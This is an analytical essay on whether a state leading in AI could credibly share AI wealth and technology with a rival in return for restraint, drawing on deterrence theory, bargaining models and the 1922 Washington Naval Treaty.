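An attacker that destroys 99% of its opponent's launchers still faces an 87% chance of a nuclear explosion on its territory. A missile defence that could not stop an attack by all 200 of the opponent's missiles would cut that chance to 18%. A trailing state might therefore object to a rival's missile defences even if they plainly could not stop a full-scale attack.

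The table probably overstates the attacker's prospects, because failures would not be independent. If one submarine escapes, a dozen missiles may escape with it. A cyberattack that missed a single backup link might let the whole surviving force launch. But a successful attack on the command system might stop every missile at once.

In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani accepted that AI could improve tracking, hacking and missile defence, but doubted that it would give any leader enough confidence to attack. The attacker would need near-perfect success against many kinds of target almost simultaneously, and could never rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy. Even a leader who trusted an AI system's estimate of a 99% chance of success would have to consider what would happen if the estimate were wrong.

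Physics also limits what a lead in AI could achieve militarily. The American Physical Society (2025), in *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, judged that reliable defence against even a small number of fairly simple long-range missiles would remain a formidable challenge over the following 15 years. An interceptor meant to hit a missile while its fuel is burning has only a few minutes to reach it, and AI cannot extend that time. But AI might make interceptors cheap enough to station in much larger numbers, and a forecast based on ordinary engineering progress is less reliable if AI comes to do most of the engineering.

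The trailing state would also respond. It could build decoys, move its launchers more often or use AI to hide them. It could also build more weapons, as China is already doing. The US Defense Department estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 operational warheads and would have over 1,000 by 2030. In the example above, doubling the launchers to 400 would raise the average number that survive a 99% effective attack from two to four. A deal that stopped China's AI programme but not its nuclear programme would still let it build more weapons, and the transfer could help pay for them.

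The two sides of this debate seem to have leads of different sizes in mind. A seven-month lead is very unlikely to be enough to defeat a large nuclear arsenal, because the sensors and interceptors would take longer to build and the rival could watch much of the construction. A lead that compounded for ten years and left one economy 100 times the size of the other might well be enough, because the leading state could afford to cover the oceans with sensors and build hundreds of thousands of interceptors. How safe a deterrent is therefore depends largely on the conditions in Sytsma's model, which are very uncertain.

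Better analysis of data from existing sensors is a partial exception, because it requires little new construction and a rival might never notice it. A government that suspected its submarines could now be detected might prepare to launch at the first warning of an attack, or allow local commanders to fire without orders. Both measures would strengthen deterrence but also make accidental nuclear war more likely. Finke lists a failure of mutual deterrence among the dangers that could lead states to seek limits on AI.

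### Pressure below the nuclear threshold

A few surviving warheads might be enough to prevent an invasion. In Powell's model, they keep the cost of war so high that the leading state cannot credibly threaten to start one. But a government can hardly threaten to destroy itself and its rival over fishing rights or a tariff. When nuclear weapons make all-out war unthinkable, states may feel freer to use force in smaller ways, which strategists call the stability–instability paradox.

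A leading state with much better drones and hackers might disable a port's computers for a week or blockade a disputed island, leaving its rival to choose between giving way and threatening a nuclear war it does not want. That threat would be much less believable in a minor dispute than when the rival's survival was at stake. The leading state might therefore win many small concessions without ever being able to demand a large one, though the small ones could eventually add up to a large one.

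Whether a lead in AI gives a state military dominance depends partly on the terms it wants to impose. A trailing state that accepted a transfer and kept its deterrent could expect to remain independent but lose ground in disputes over borders, shipping and trade. It could at least try to put a price on those losses and ask the leading state to cover them.

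## What different kinds of AI transfer do to the gap between states

Under proposals for AI benefit-sharing, the leading state could transfer cash, shares in AI companies, access to models, computing power or technical help. Some of these would protect the trailing state better than cash could, but they would also help it catch up, so the leading state has reason to withhold them.

### The case for sharing

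*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the fullest survey of the options. It sorts them by what is shared: the inputs for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money those systems earn. Much of the report concerns poorer countries, which might otherwise wait a long time for the benefits or come to depend on foreign technology. It also discusses sharing as a way for leading states to win partners, spread safety standards and make a race to develop AI less intense.

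One argument is that states race partly because they fear coming second. If the leading state credibly promises to share its windfall and some useful technology, coming second is less bad. A trailing state might then do better by cutting its own AI spending and accepting what the leader shares.

Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a trailing state and coming second is worth nothing. An extra research programme would cost 8 and raise the state's chance of winning by ten percentage points, which is worth 10, so the state goes ahead. If the leading state promises 30 to the runner-up, winning is only 70 better than coming second. The programme is now worth 7, so the state drops it. But if coming second also brings a loss of security that the government values at 100, winning is 170 better even after the payment. The programme is then worth 17, so the state runs it.

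Paying states to stop their AI programmes can also reward them for having one, so a middle power with no serious programme might start one in the hope of being paid to end it.

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep dangerous systems away from non-members, partly by controlling the supply of chips. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation and go mainly to countries in the Global South, which could choose among subsidised models, computing power to run them, training and cash. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join, but expects the scheme to be much weaker if China stays out and succeeds in building its own chip industry.

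Neither proposal has much to offer a close rival. Dennis and colleagues consider competitor states only briefly. They suggest that if the United States became extremely dominant, it might offer competitors restricted and conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. They add that such a programme would face greater political and security difficulties than others. The offer would also come only once the United States was dominant, whereas a deal to end a race has to persuade the trailing state before that.

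Some advocates of strategic sharing distinguish benefits, which leave the balance of power roughly as it was, from power. Power might mean the leading state's best model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), offensive weapons, or a veto over how that state develops AI. These advocates suspect that benefits alone would not persuade China to stop. Benefits and power overlap, since a large enough sum of money that nobody can take back is also a kind of power.

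The table compares the main kinds of transfer as they would look to a close rival with its own engineers and AI companies.

| Transfer | What the rival gains | Military use | Can the leading state stop it? | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Whatever others will sell it | High if it can buy arms | It can stop future payments | Smaller in wealth, unchanged in AI |
| Shares in AI companies | A fraction of the profits | Same as money | Yes, if the companies are on its territory | Grows as profits grow |
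| Online access to models | The models' work | Limited, because the leading state can watch | Yes, at once | Smaller in income, but with more dependence |
| Downloadable models | Its own copies | High | No | Smaller until the models go out of date |
| Rented computing power | The means to train its own models | High unless the provider monitors it | Yes | Smaller while the rental lasts |
| Chips it owns | The same, on its own soil | High | It can only withhold new ones | Smaller for several years |
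| Know-how | Better results from its own chips | High | No | Smaller for as long as the methods are useful |

### Money and shares

Dennis and colleagues point out that cash is the most flexible transfer, because a recipient can spend it on AI or on anything else. For a rival, that flexibility depends on what others will sell it. Under American export controls, China could receive a trillion dollars and might still be unable to buy the best AI chips legally. But it could spend the money on submarines or on its own chip industry, so a large payment could still harm the United States despite the controls.

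If a state received shares in AI companies instead of fixed payments, its income would grow with their profits. The GovAI survey describes a multilateral "AI Growth Bond", in which a group of governments would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. If a trailing state owned 10% of the leading state's AI companies, it would receive 10 from profits of 100, and 100 from profits of 1,000. A fixed payment of 10 would by then be only 1% of profits. But if the remaining profits stayed in the leading state, the gap between the two states' incomes from these companies would grow from 80 to 800.

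Shares would also give the trailing state a reason not to sabotage data centres that earn it money. But the companies would operate under the leading state's laws, and a military AI system built by that state's government might never earn a profit to share. Voting rights could help, though a government is unlikely to let its main rival vote on how to run its most powerful technology.

Under another proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, perhaps a noticeable fraction of world economic output. This would do little to calm a race between states, because the trailing state might already have lost by the time a company earned that much.

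### Access to models

A leading state can let other states use a model without giving them the model itself. Users send requests over the internet, and the provider can record the requests, refuse some of them or close a user's account. In January 2025, the American companies OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded China from their official services.

Access to AI hosted on the leading state's servers is the easiest transfer for that state to accept. It would do little for a rival's security, because the rival's army would be unlikely to run its war plans through an enemy's servers. The rival's economy might benefit a great deal, but its hospitals and factories could come to rely on a service that the leading state could threaten to withdraw.

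The leading state could limit the risk further by offering only older models. If Chinese models trail by about seven months, as Epoch AI estimates, a year-old American model would be worse than what China already had. If China then stopped developing its own models while the Americans continued, the year-old models on offer would overtake China's after about five months, and their lead would keep growing. A middle power three years behind would benefit immediately, which is another reason sharing is easier with middle powers than with a close rival.

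Once a state has downloaded an AI model, the supplier can't shut it off. The state can run the model on its own machines, remove its safeguards and retrain it for military work. A downloadable model would reassure a trailing state much more than an online account would. But some models are already free for anyone to download, and a leading state can't get a rival to show restraint by offering those.

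### Computing power and know-how

Chips are scarce, so a state that gives some away loses the computing power its rival gains. If the leading state has 100 units of computing power and its rival has 40, a transfer of 10 leaves them with 90 and 50, and the gap falls from 60 to 40. When the leading state shares know-how, it keeps what it teaches. A training method that made the rival's 40 units as productive as 50 would reduce the gap by only 10. But the leading state can't take back a method it has taught, whereas it can switch off chips it rents out.

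These inputs are worth most together. Dennis and colleagues note that computing power does little for a country without the engineers to use it. Sharing with poor countries is harder because they may need chips, training and reliable electricity all at once. China already has the engineers, so chips alone would help it a lot. So a package that the United States could safely give to Kenya might be dangerous to give to China.

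Monitoring could reduce the danger. Cloud providers could check what kind of work their customers were running, and chip makers might build limits into future chips, although such limits still need a lot of research. Either method would let the leading state see its rival's projects and possibly stop them. Closer monitoring would therefore make the transfer less reassuring to the recipient.

### Why reassurance alarms the leading state

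O'Keefe thinks sharing has to both empower the recipients and survive their defection. A state should not be able to leave the agreement and keep chips and model weights that it could use against the other members.

A programme for a poor country can often empower it without threatening anyone, as a better electricity grid does. Doing the same for a rival that is being asked to accept military inferiority is much harder. The rival wants protection that would still work if the leading state turned hostile, but any protection that worked without the leading state's consent would also work if the rival broke the agreement.

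Defensive technology is a partial exception. The United States already shares data on objects in orbit with China, because a collision between satellites could harm both. It might also share AI that finds and repairs security flaws, which would make the trailing state harder to coerce. But the same AI could probably find flaws in American systems, and China would have to trust that software from its main rival contained no hidden flaws. Missile defences would be even harder to share, because they would weaken the leading state's nuclear deterrent.

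### When catching up makes a race more dangerous

Leading states also have a less selfish reason to hesitate. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI technology could narrow the gap enough to draw a trailing state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. They base this on *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which models two states competing to be first to use a powerful but dangerous technology.

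In the model, each state's knowledge grows by chance. In every round, a state can wait or deploy some version of the technology. Deploying a more capable version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. A state with more knowledge can deploy the same version more safely. Stafford and colleagues set the harm from a disaster at 1 and the harm from a rival's victory at a value between 0 and 1, which they call enmity.

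A single round shows why catching up can have opposite effects. If the trailing state waits, it loses the race. If it deploys while it is behind, it has a 20% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Shared technology raises the chance of winning to 29% and lowers the chance of disaster to 1%. Either way, it loses in all other cases. The table gives the value of each choice to the trailing state.

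| Enmity | Waits | Deploys while behind | Deploys after catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

With enmity at 0.2, the trailing state waits while it is behind but deploys once it has the shared technology, so sharing raises the risk of a disaster from zero to 1%. With enmity at 0.6, the trailing state would have deployed even without the shared technology, and sharing reduces the risk from 10% to 1%.

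The full model produces a similar result. Catching up makes the race more dangerous if the states are only moderately hostile or the trailing state was too weak to have much chance. It makes the race safer if the states are very hostile and the trailing state was already capable. The warning about sharing therefore applies only to the first case, and the second may fit the United States and China better.

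States cannot share technology in Stafford and colleagues' model, so applying it to benefit-sharing goes beyond what the model covers. The speed of research is also fixed, so a state races harder by taking more risks with what it has rather than by spending more to get ahead.

Even help with safety can backfire. In one example with fairly low enmity, neither state used the most powerful version of its AI when each use carried more than about a 20% chance of disaster, but both always used it when the chance was below about 17%. A modest improvement in safety could therefore lead states to deploy AI they had considered too dangerous to use.

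A leading state might not share its technology even when sharing would be safer for everyone. In the high-enmity example, the transfer cuts the risk of disaster by nine percentage points but raises the rival's chance of winning from 20% to 29%. A state that cared enough about its position might keep the technology and accept the greater danger.

### Sharing old discoveries in return for restraint

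*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain that would keep the gap constant. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. In the AI version, the trailing state stops its research, and the leading state hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either side breaks the agreement, both can go back to racing.

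The two states split the benefit of any discovery they both have, and a state that alone has a discovery keeps the whole benefit. In one of the paper's examples, each discovery is worth 0.9 per period. The table uses that value for a leading state with 12 discoveries and a trailing state with 10.

| Situation | Leading state | Trailing state | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6.30 | 4.50 | 1.80 |
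| The leading state makes a discovery and shares nothing | 7.20 | 4.50 | 2.70 |
| It makes a discovery and shares an older one | 6.75 | 4.95 | 1.80 |

Sharing gives each state an extra 0.45, so by Grieco's formula the trailing state should welcome it no matter how sensitive it is to gaps. The trailing state also stays close enough to threaten to resume racing if the leading state breaks the agreement. With cash payments, that threat would weaken as the technology gap grew, although Stafford and Trager find some cases in which only cash would work.

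In the same example, the bargain works only when the trailing state is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race. If it is three or more behind, the leading state sees too little danger to share. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing, the bargain fails whatever the size of the gap, because the leading state has less to fear from a race. A trailing state may therefore have to look threatening to get an offer.

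The gap stays steady only until the leading state discovers transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race in the model and that the leader does not share. In the example, the winner then gains 1 in every later period and the loser loses 4. Including this breakthrough raises the gap from 1.8 to 7.7. The trailing state accepts the bargain because it would probably have lost anyway, and it avoids the cost of research and some of the accidents that a race would cause. A government that expected the breakthrough to end its independence might put the loss far above 4 and prefer even a poor chance of winning.

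### What the United States and China restrict

Current policy shows that leading states are far from making such offers. An American rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explains that the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS 2026).

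According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. This applies wherever the data centre is. Data centres that already serve such customers on that scale have 90 days to get a licence. The government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

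Rented computing power is easier to cut off than chips in China, yet the United States now restricts it too, even when the customer would pay full price. The restriction will presumably cost American chip makers some sales. The government seems willing to give up an absolute gain to keep China from getting a more important one, as Grieco would expect.

Powell's account also fits, because computing power has military uses. Morrison Foerster describes American controls since 2022 as meant to limit Chinese companies' ability to build frontier AI for both military and civilian purposes. The same chips can serve either purpose, so a government worried only about weapons might write much the same rule, even though including civilian AI suggests a concern about China's overall position.

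The rule also loosens some controls by removing most of a January 2025 regulation, including a category for controlling exports of model weights. BIS still wants the rest of the world to adopt American technology. But the rivalry also burdens other countries. The government now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that the chips will end up elsewhere, with an exception for American companies operating there.

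Some of this caution extends to partners. The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommended working with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on data centres, with safeguards to keep either from overtaking the United States in computing power.

China has export controls of its own. In August 2020 it added several AI techniques to its list of technologies that companies need a licence to export, including techniques for recommending content to individual users. Observers widely took this to cover the recommendation system of TikTok, a video app whose Chinese owner, ByteDance, was under American pressure to sell it. Foreigners could still use the app, but a buyer could not get the technology behind it without the Chinese government's approval. This suggests that a state may restrict exports of its AI technology even when it is behind its main rival.

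Export controls also give a leading state a concession it can offer cheaply. Dennis and colleagues worry that such a state could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then relax the restrictions in return for an agreement that preserves its lead. Lifting the November rule would cost the American government no money and would give Chinese companies computing power they want. But China would probably compare the offer with what those companies could rent before November, and might see little reason to give up its AI programme to regain that access.

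## Whether a dominant state can be held to its payments

A government that lifts an export rule can bring it back a year later, and a leading state could reverse anything else it offers in much the same way. A trailing state might refuse a deal because it thinks the payment is too small for what it gives up, but it might also refuse a payment it is happy with because it doubts that the leading state will keep making it.

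The trailing state may complain that the payments are too small or that they will not last. If the leading state offers 20 a year and the trailing state wants 30, another 10 would be enough. But if the trailing state expects the payments to stop as soon as it can no longer object, even a promise of 60 would change very little. Grieco's formula covers only the first complaint, because it takes both sides' gains as given. The second concerns a kind of cheating that tit for tat may not deter.

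### The peace a declining state has to accept

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) gives the standard account of this difficulty, which political scientists call a commitment problem. A state cannot bind itself to a promise that it will later have both the power and the motive to break. In Fearon's model, two states divide something valuable year after year while one of them grows stronger. War is destructive, so both would do better with some peaceful division. But the rising state will later be able to demand a larger share, and the other will have to accept. The declining state foresees this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

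This can happen without any bad intentions. The states in the model perfectly understand each other's motives, which never change, so this differs from Waltz's worry about what a partner will want in ten years. The declining state doesn't have to expect an invasion either. In Fearon's words, it attacks "because it fears the peace it will have to accept".

One of Fearon's examples is 1914, when the growth of Russia's army alarmed German leaders. Russia might have gained by promising not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy, and Russia would have been tempted to pursue one. He argues that this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though not that it caused the war by itself.

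### When power shifts too fast for any promise

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be before no promise will do. Bargaining breaks down if, from one period to the next, the rising state's strength grows by more than the two states save by not fighting. In symbols, the declining state fights if

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

where B is the value of everything the two states will have to divide from now on, M₁ is what the rising state could secure by force, M₂ is what the declining state could secure by force, and δ is the weight they put on the next period.

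The reasoning behind the formula is that the rising state will never settle for less than it could take by force, so it can credibly promise the declining state only what would be left over. It can also offer everything there is to divide today. If the promise and this offer together are worth less than the declining state could secure by fighting now, the declining state fights.

Suppose two states have 100 a year to divide for ten years, and value later years as much as earlier ones. Today they are evenly matched, and a fight would destroy 10 a year, so each could expect 45 a year from fighting now. After three years the leading state becomes dominant. It would then be sure to win a fight, which would destroy only 5 a year and leave it with 95. To keep the trailing state from fighting, the leading state promises to pay it 50 a year for all ten years.

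| What the trailing state gets | Each year, years 1–3 | Each year, years 4–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading state keeps its promise | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Payments stop after three years | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| The most the leading state can credibly offer | 100 | 5 | 335 |
| The trailing state acts now | 45 | 45 | 450 |

Both states would sign this deal if a court could enforce it, since each would get 500 and neither could get more than 450 by fighting. But from the fourth year the leading state does better by keeping the money. Even if it handed over everything for the first three years, the trailing state could count on only 335. The formula gives the same answer, because the amount the leading state could secure by force rises by 215, from 450 today to 665 after three years (seven years at 95), while avoiding a fight saves only 100.

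A smaller shift would leave room for a deal. If the leading state could later secure only 75 a year, the trailing state could count on 25 in each of the last seven years, or 175 in total. It would then need 275 of the 300 available in the first three years. A credible deal has to pay the trailing state most of its money in the early years, when the leading state has earned the least from AI.

For two very patient states, how large a shift in power must be to lead to war depends only on how destructive the war would be. If it would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, a rise of just over 11 percentage points in the rival's chance of winning is enough. Even a rise to complete dominance would not lead to war if the war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, and a nuclear war would presumably destroy more than half.

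### Would the trailing state act first?

A trailing state has options short of nuclear war. It could sabotage its rival's data centres, or reject the deal and keep racing.

Analysts disagree about the risk of a preventive war over superintelligence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument and finds a significant risk of war shortly before one state builds superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that states have fought preventive wars before but gives three reasons to doubt that they would in this case: officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and a strike on data centres in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power.

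These are good reasons to doubt that the trailing state would attack, but they aren't reasons for it to accept the payments. A government can refuse an offer quietly and without military force. If the commitment problem affects AI deals, it will probably cause failed negotiations much more often than wars.

### How cash payments unravel

Promised payments can fail even if neither state would ever go to war. Stafford and Trager tested a version of their AI race model in which the leading state pays the trailing state in cash to stay out. The leading state pays to avoid a race, but its lead grows while the trailing state stands still, so it worries less about a race and has less reason to keep paying.

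Suppose a renewed race would cost the leading state 30 a year now, 20 after its next discovery and 10 after the one after that. The trailing state wants 15 a year to stay out of the race. It can expect the payments to end at the second discovery, when racing would cost the leading state less than paying, so it should start racing again before then, while it still has a chance. The leading state can predict this and has little reason to pay a state that is about to leave the deal. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, back to the day the deal is signed.

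In some versions of the model, cash deals hold. If discoveries are rare, the trailing state can collect payments for many years even when the leading state is only one discovery away from stopping them, so leaving early would mean giving up that money. The deals unravel when discoveries come quickly but the final breakthrough is still far off. A trailing state that expects rapid progress in AI therefore has more reason to distrust a promise of annual payments.

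### Transfers that rest on goodwill

A similar problem could arise inside a country. In the Epoch AI essay *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) ask how governments might support people if machines took over most valuable work. They compare proposals by how much control each gives people over the capital that produces the income. A cash benefit gives them little control beyond their votes. Shares give them more, because shareholders have a say in the company and collect dividends wherever it moves. A deliberately extreme proposal gives them the most, by letting them own equipment with a switch to shut it down or destroy it, much as workers can withdraw their labour in a strike.

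A "philanthropic equilibrium", as Trammell and Ho call it, is at the weak end of the scale. The owners of the robots value one another's cooperation, which happens to depend on each of them making an annual gift to everyone else. A shock or a new bargain among the owners could end the gifts. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this arrangement.

Cash payments from a dominant state to a former rival would be very close to a gift. The rival's citizens cannot vote in the dominant state, and there may be no other owner of AI wealth powerful enough to insist on the payments. The rival would therefore have good reason to ask for something it could control.

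### What could secure the payments

**Payment in advance** leaves the leading state nothing to withhold, but Stafford and Trager point out that the trailing state could then take the money and keep racing. The leading state could instead pay in instalments, each in return for a step in closing down the trailing state's AI programme. Fearon later showed, in work that Powell describes, that a state can give up sources of power peacefully if each concession shifts the balance only slightly. A sudden, large shift can still cause a war, and closing the last large data centre might be one.

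A large advance payment is also weaker evidence of good intentions than it seems. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that a state planning to abuse its dominance would pay a large advance at least as willingly as an honest state, because it has even more to gain from being left alone until it is ready. If the paying state is militarily dominant, the recipient can rely only on what it has already consumed or turned into something hard to take.

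**Assets in the trailing state's own territory** would protect it from frozen accounts and hostile courts. The leading state might build data centres or drug factories there and hand over control. To get them back, it would have to invade or threaten to. A switch like Trammell and Ho's could make even an invasion pointless by letting the trailing state wreck the equipment first. But a dominant state could make other threats until the trailing state gave in, or stop supplying new chips and wait for the old ones to become obsolete. Such assets would therefore be secure in an ordinary dispute, but not against a dominant state unless something else deterred it from attacking.

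Equity gives the trailing state a legal claim on future profits that doesn't depend on a new decision to pay each year. Its value depends on the courts of the country where the companies operate, and if that country is dominant, nobody outside it can enforce the claim. A leading state that seized a foreign government's shares might frighten its other investors, especially if the shares sat in the same funds as everyone else's. That risk offers some protection against a government that is short of money, but much less against one that has decided its rival is an enemy, since other investors may believe they are in no danger themselves.

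**Escrow** means placing assets with a third party, who returns them if the leading state keeps its promise. In the ten-year example, the leading state would still owe 350 after the third year. If it had 400 in escrow, it would lose more by stopping the payments than it would save. Patell and Guest consider such arrangements among the more promising signals because they don't rely on anyone's outrage, but they note that there is little precedent and that the gains from using a decisive advantage could be far larger than the deposit. A deposit of 400 might secure the instalments but fail to protect a disputed island. It is also unclear who could hold the deposit, since even Switzerland, whose banks can resist lawsuits, could not resist a state that had neutralised the arsenals of the great powers.

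**Mutual dependence** works if the trailing state supplies something the leading state needs, such as chip components or processed minerals. Suppose an embargo would cost the leading state 70 a year and the payments cost 50. The leading state would keep paying. If it then builds its own mines and finds substitutes, the cost of an embargo might fall to 20, and the payments would no longer be safe. AI that speeds up research would make substitutes easier to find, so this protection is likely to weaken as the leading state becomes dominant. It can still be useful in the meantime, particularly for a short deal.

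**A retained deterrent** does more than any of these, although it can't enforce payment, because no government could credibly threaten nuclear war over a missed instalment. It can stop the leading state from seizing what it has already handed over, which makes assets on the trailing state's own territory much safer. A trailing state would be unwise to accept either the deterrent or the assets as a substitute for the other. However, a deterrent can't protect against a state that is militarily dominant in the strict sense, because a state whose most serious demands can still be deterred isn't fully dominant.

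Fearon's own remedy is for a rising state to give away some of its new strength, which may benefit it by removing the reason to attack it. He compares this to the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that had gained territory was expected to let others gain too, and sometimes did. For AI, this would mean sharing capability as well as money, as in the exchange of old discoveries for restraint that Stafford and Trager describe.

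### Building restraint into the AI

Patell and Guest also discuss making dominance harder to abuse. The leading state could train its AI systems to refuse to help threaten another country's survival, or keep those systems from acquiring the abilities needed to do so. If this worked and everyone could see that it did, other states would hardly need a promise.

The technical obstacles are severe. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. A rival would have to check that the systems it knew about were safe, that nobody had retrained them afterwards, and that no secret ones existed. An obedient research system might also invent a weapon component while working on something harmless, or help build a successor without the restriction. Even a perfect restriction would protect the trailing state's survival more than its income, because the leading state could stop paying without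 threatening that survival.

### Promises that powerful states keep

Powerful states may be more faithful than the argument so far suggests. The United States has kept troops in Germany and Japan since 1945, at considerable cost. Patell and Guest add that at times in the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to maximize its chance of winning a nuclear war. Trammell and Ho observe that almost every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, including many of the elderly and disabled, and they see no law of nature that requires such transfers to end.

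Reputation gives states some reason to keep their word. A state that breaks a promise may find it harder to make the next agreement, and voters may punish a leader who embarrasses the country. Patell and Guest doubt that either consequence would be enough to hold a dominant state to its payments. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary if the United States came out ahead, and other governments can punish a state only if it still needs something from them, which a truly dominant state might not. Patell and Guest do acknowledge that ruling as a tyrant has disadvantages compared with just growing richer than everyone else.

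Domestic law offers a little more protection, at least against casual default. A payment written into a statute continues until someone makes the effort to repeal it, and companies that profit from the deal would lobby to keep it. But welfare payments are protected by voters as well as laws, while a foreign rival would depend on a legislature it had no part in electing. In many countries, a new majority could quickly end the payments.

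The value of alliances is probably the strongest of the three reasons, but it protects the wrong countries, allies rather than adversaries. A leading state that depends on its allies for chips or bases will want to look trustworthy to them, so a middle power inside the alliance can expect its transfer to continue while that dependence lasts. The allies may not care much how the leading state treats a common adversary, and some might be relieved to see payments to it stop. A signed assurance doesn't help much without one of these motives behind it, as Ukraine found with the assurances it received in 1994.

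A trailing state does not need to be certain of payment before it signs. Patell and Guest stress that a rival may doubt that decisive dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that it would want to abuse it, and each doubt reduces the reassurance needed. In the ten-year example, the deal is worth 500 if the leading state keeps its promise and 150 if it stops after three years, while acting now is worth 450. The trailing state should therefore accept if it puts the risk of default below one in seven. If it sees a 40% chance that a dominant leading state would default, it should sign when it puts the chance of dominance at 30%, for a total risk of 12%, but refuse at 50%, when the risk is 20%.

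Here a larger payment does help. At 55 a year, the most an honest leading state would pay in this example, the trailing state could tolerate a default risk of about 26%. But this figure covers only money. If default also brought a loss of independence worth another 500, the tolerable risk would fall to about 11%.

The leading state's dominance might also be temporary. If the trailing state expected to catch up by other means within five years, its safeguards would only need to last that long, and an escrow account or control over mineral supplies might be enough. But to catch up, the trailing state would have to keep enough skilled engineers and working factories, which the leading state would presumably try to forbid.

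## Past offers of wealth or security in return for a weaker position

Governments have faced offers that in some respects resemble a share of AI wealth in return for a weaker position. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than its main rival's. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control, and a year later it turned down a share in American aid. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory. None of these was a simple exchange of money for military inferiority, so the comparison depends on what the weaker state would have received, what position the deal would have left it in, and why its leaders accepted or refused.

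### Japan's smaller battle fleet, 1922

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the main naval powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap many of those they had. The treaty that followed limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan to 315,000, or 60% of the American figure, and set the same ratio for aircraft carriers (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

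Japan had asked for more. The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan* quotes a press statement by the navy minister and chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, requesting a share of total tonnage "slightly greater than 60 percent". Other Japanese admirals insisted on 70%. Japanese planners reckoned that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need about one and a half times the defender's strength. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's if Japan had 70% of American tonnage, which is below that threshold, and 1.67 times if it had 60%, which is above it.

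Katō accepted the 60% ratio after the other side agreed to Article XIX, which barred new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including the American Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii. An American fleet sent against Japan would have to fight far from any well-equipped base. If this reduced the fleet's effective strength by 15%, its advantage would fall from 1.67 to about 1.42, roughly what Japan would have faced with a 70% ratio and no limit on bases. Japan's compensation was therefore partly military, and it offset the weakness that the ratio created.

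Japan also saved money. According to *The Russo-Japanese War, World War I and the Washington Naval Conference*, a chapter in a book about the diplomat Shidehara Kijūrō, Katō had in mind the burden of naval spending and Japan's relations with the United States. He also saw an advantage in limits that would shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. According to a history of the naval treaties published by the U.S. Naval Institute, Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in American history, and President Harding privately intended to declare a naval race if the other powers refused his terms. Katō therefore had to compare 60% with the ratio Japan could afford in a race, which might well have been lower.

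The American negotiators also knew roughly what Tokyo would settle for, because press reports had indicated it and their codebreakers confirmed it by reading Japanese cables. A state bargaining with an AI leader that was unusually good at codebreaking would have the same handicap as Japan.

For several years the treaty worked well. Governments scrapped the ships they had promised to and cut their naval budgets. But on the day Japan accepted the ratio, a Japanese vice admiral, Katō Kanji, had declared that war with America had begun. After the navy minister died in 1923, Katō built a faction that demanded a 70% ratio. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace this opposition through the 1920s, when arms limitation still looked secure to observers abroad.

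The dispute was fiercest over a second treaty, signed in London in 1930. It allowed Japan almost 70% of American strength in smaller warships overall, but just over 60% in the heavy cruisers that admirals on both sides considered essential. Prime Minister Hamaguchi argued that Japan could not win an arms race, but he needed the emperor's help to get the treaty approved. Six weeks after its approval, a gunman shot him, and he eventually died of the wound. Japan later demanded equality with the two larger navies, walked out of talks in January 1936 and left the treaty system at the end of that year.

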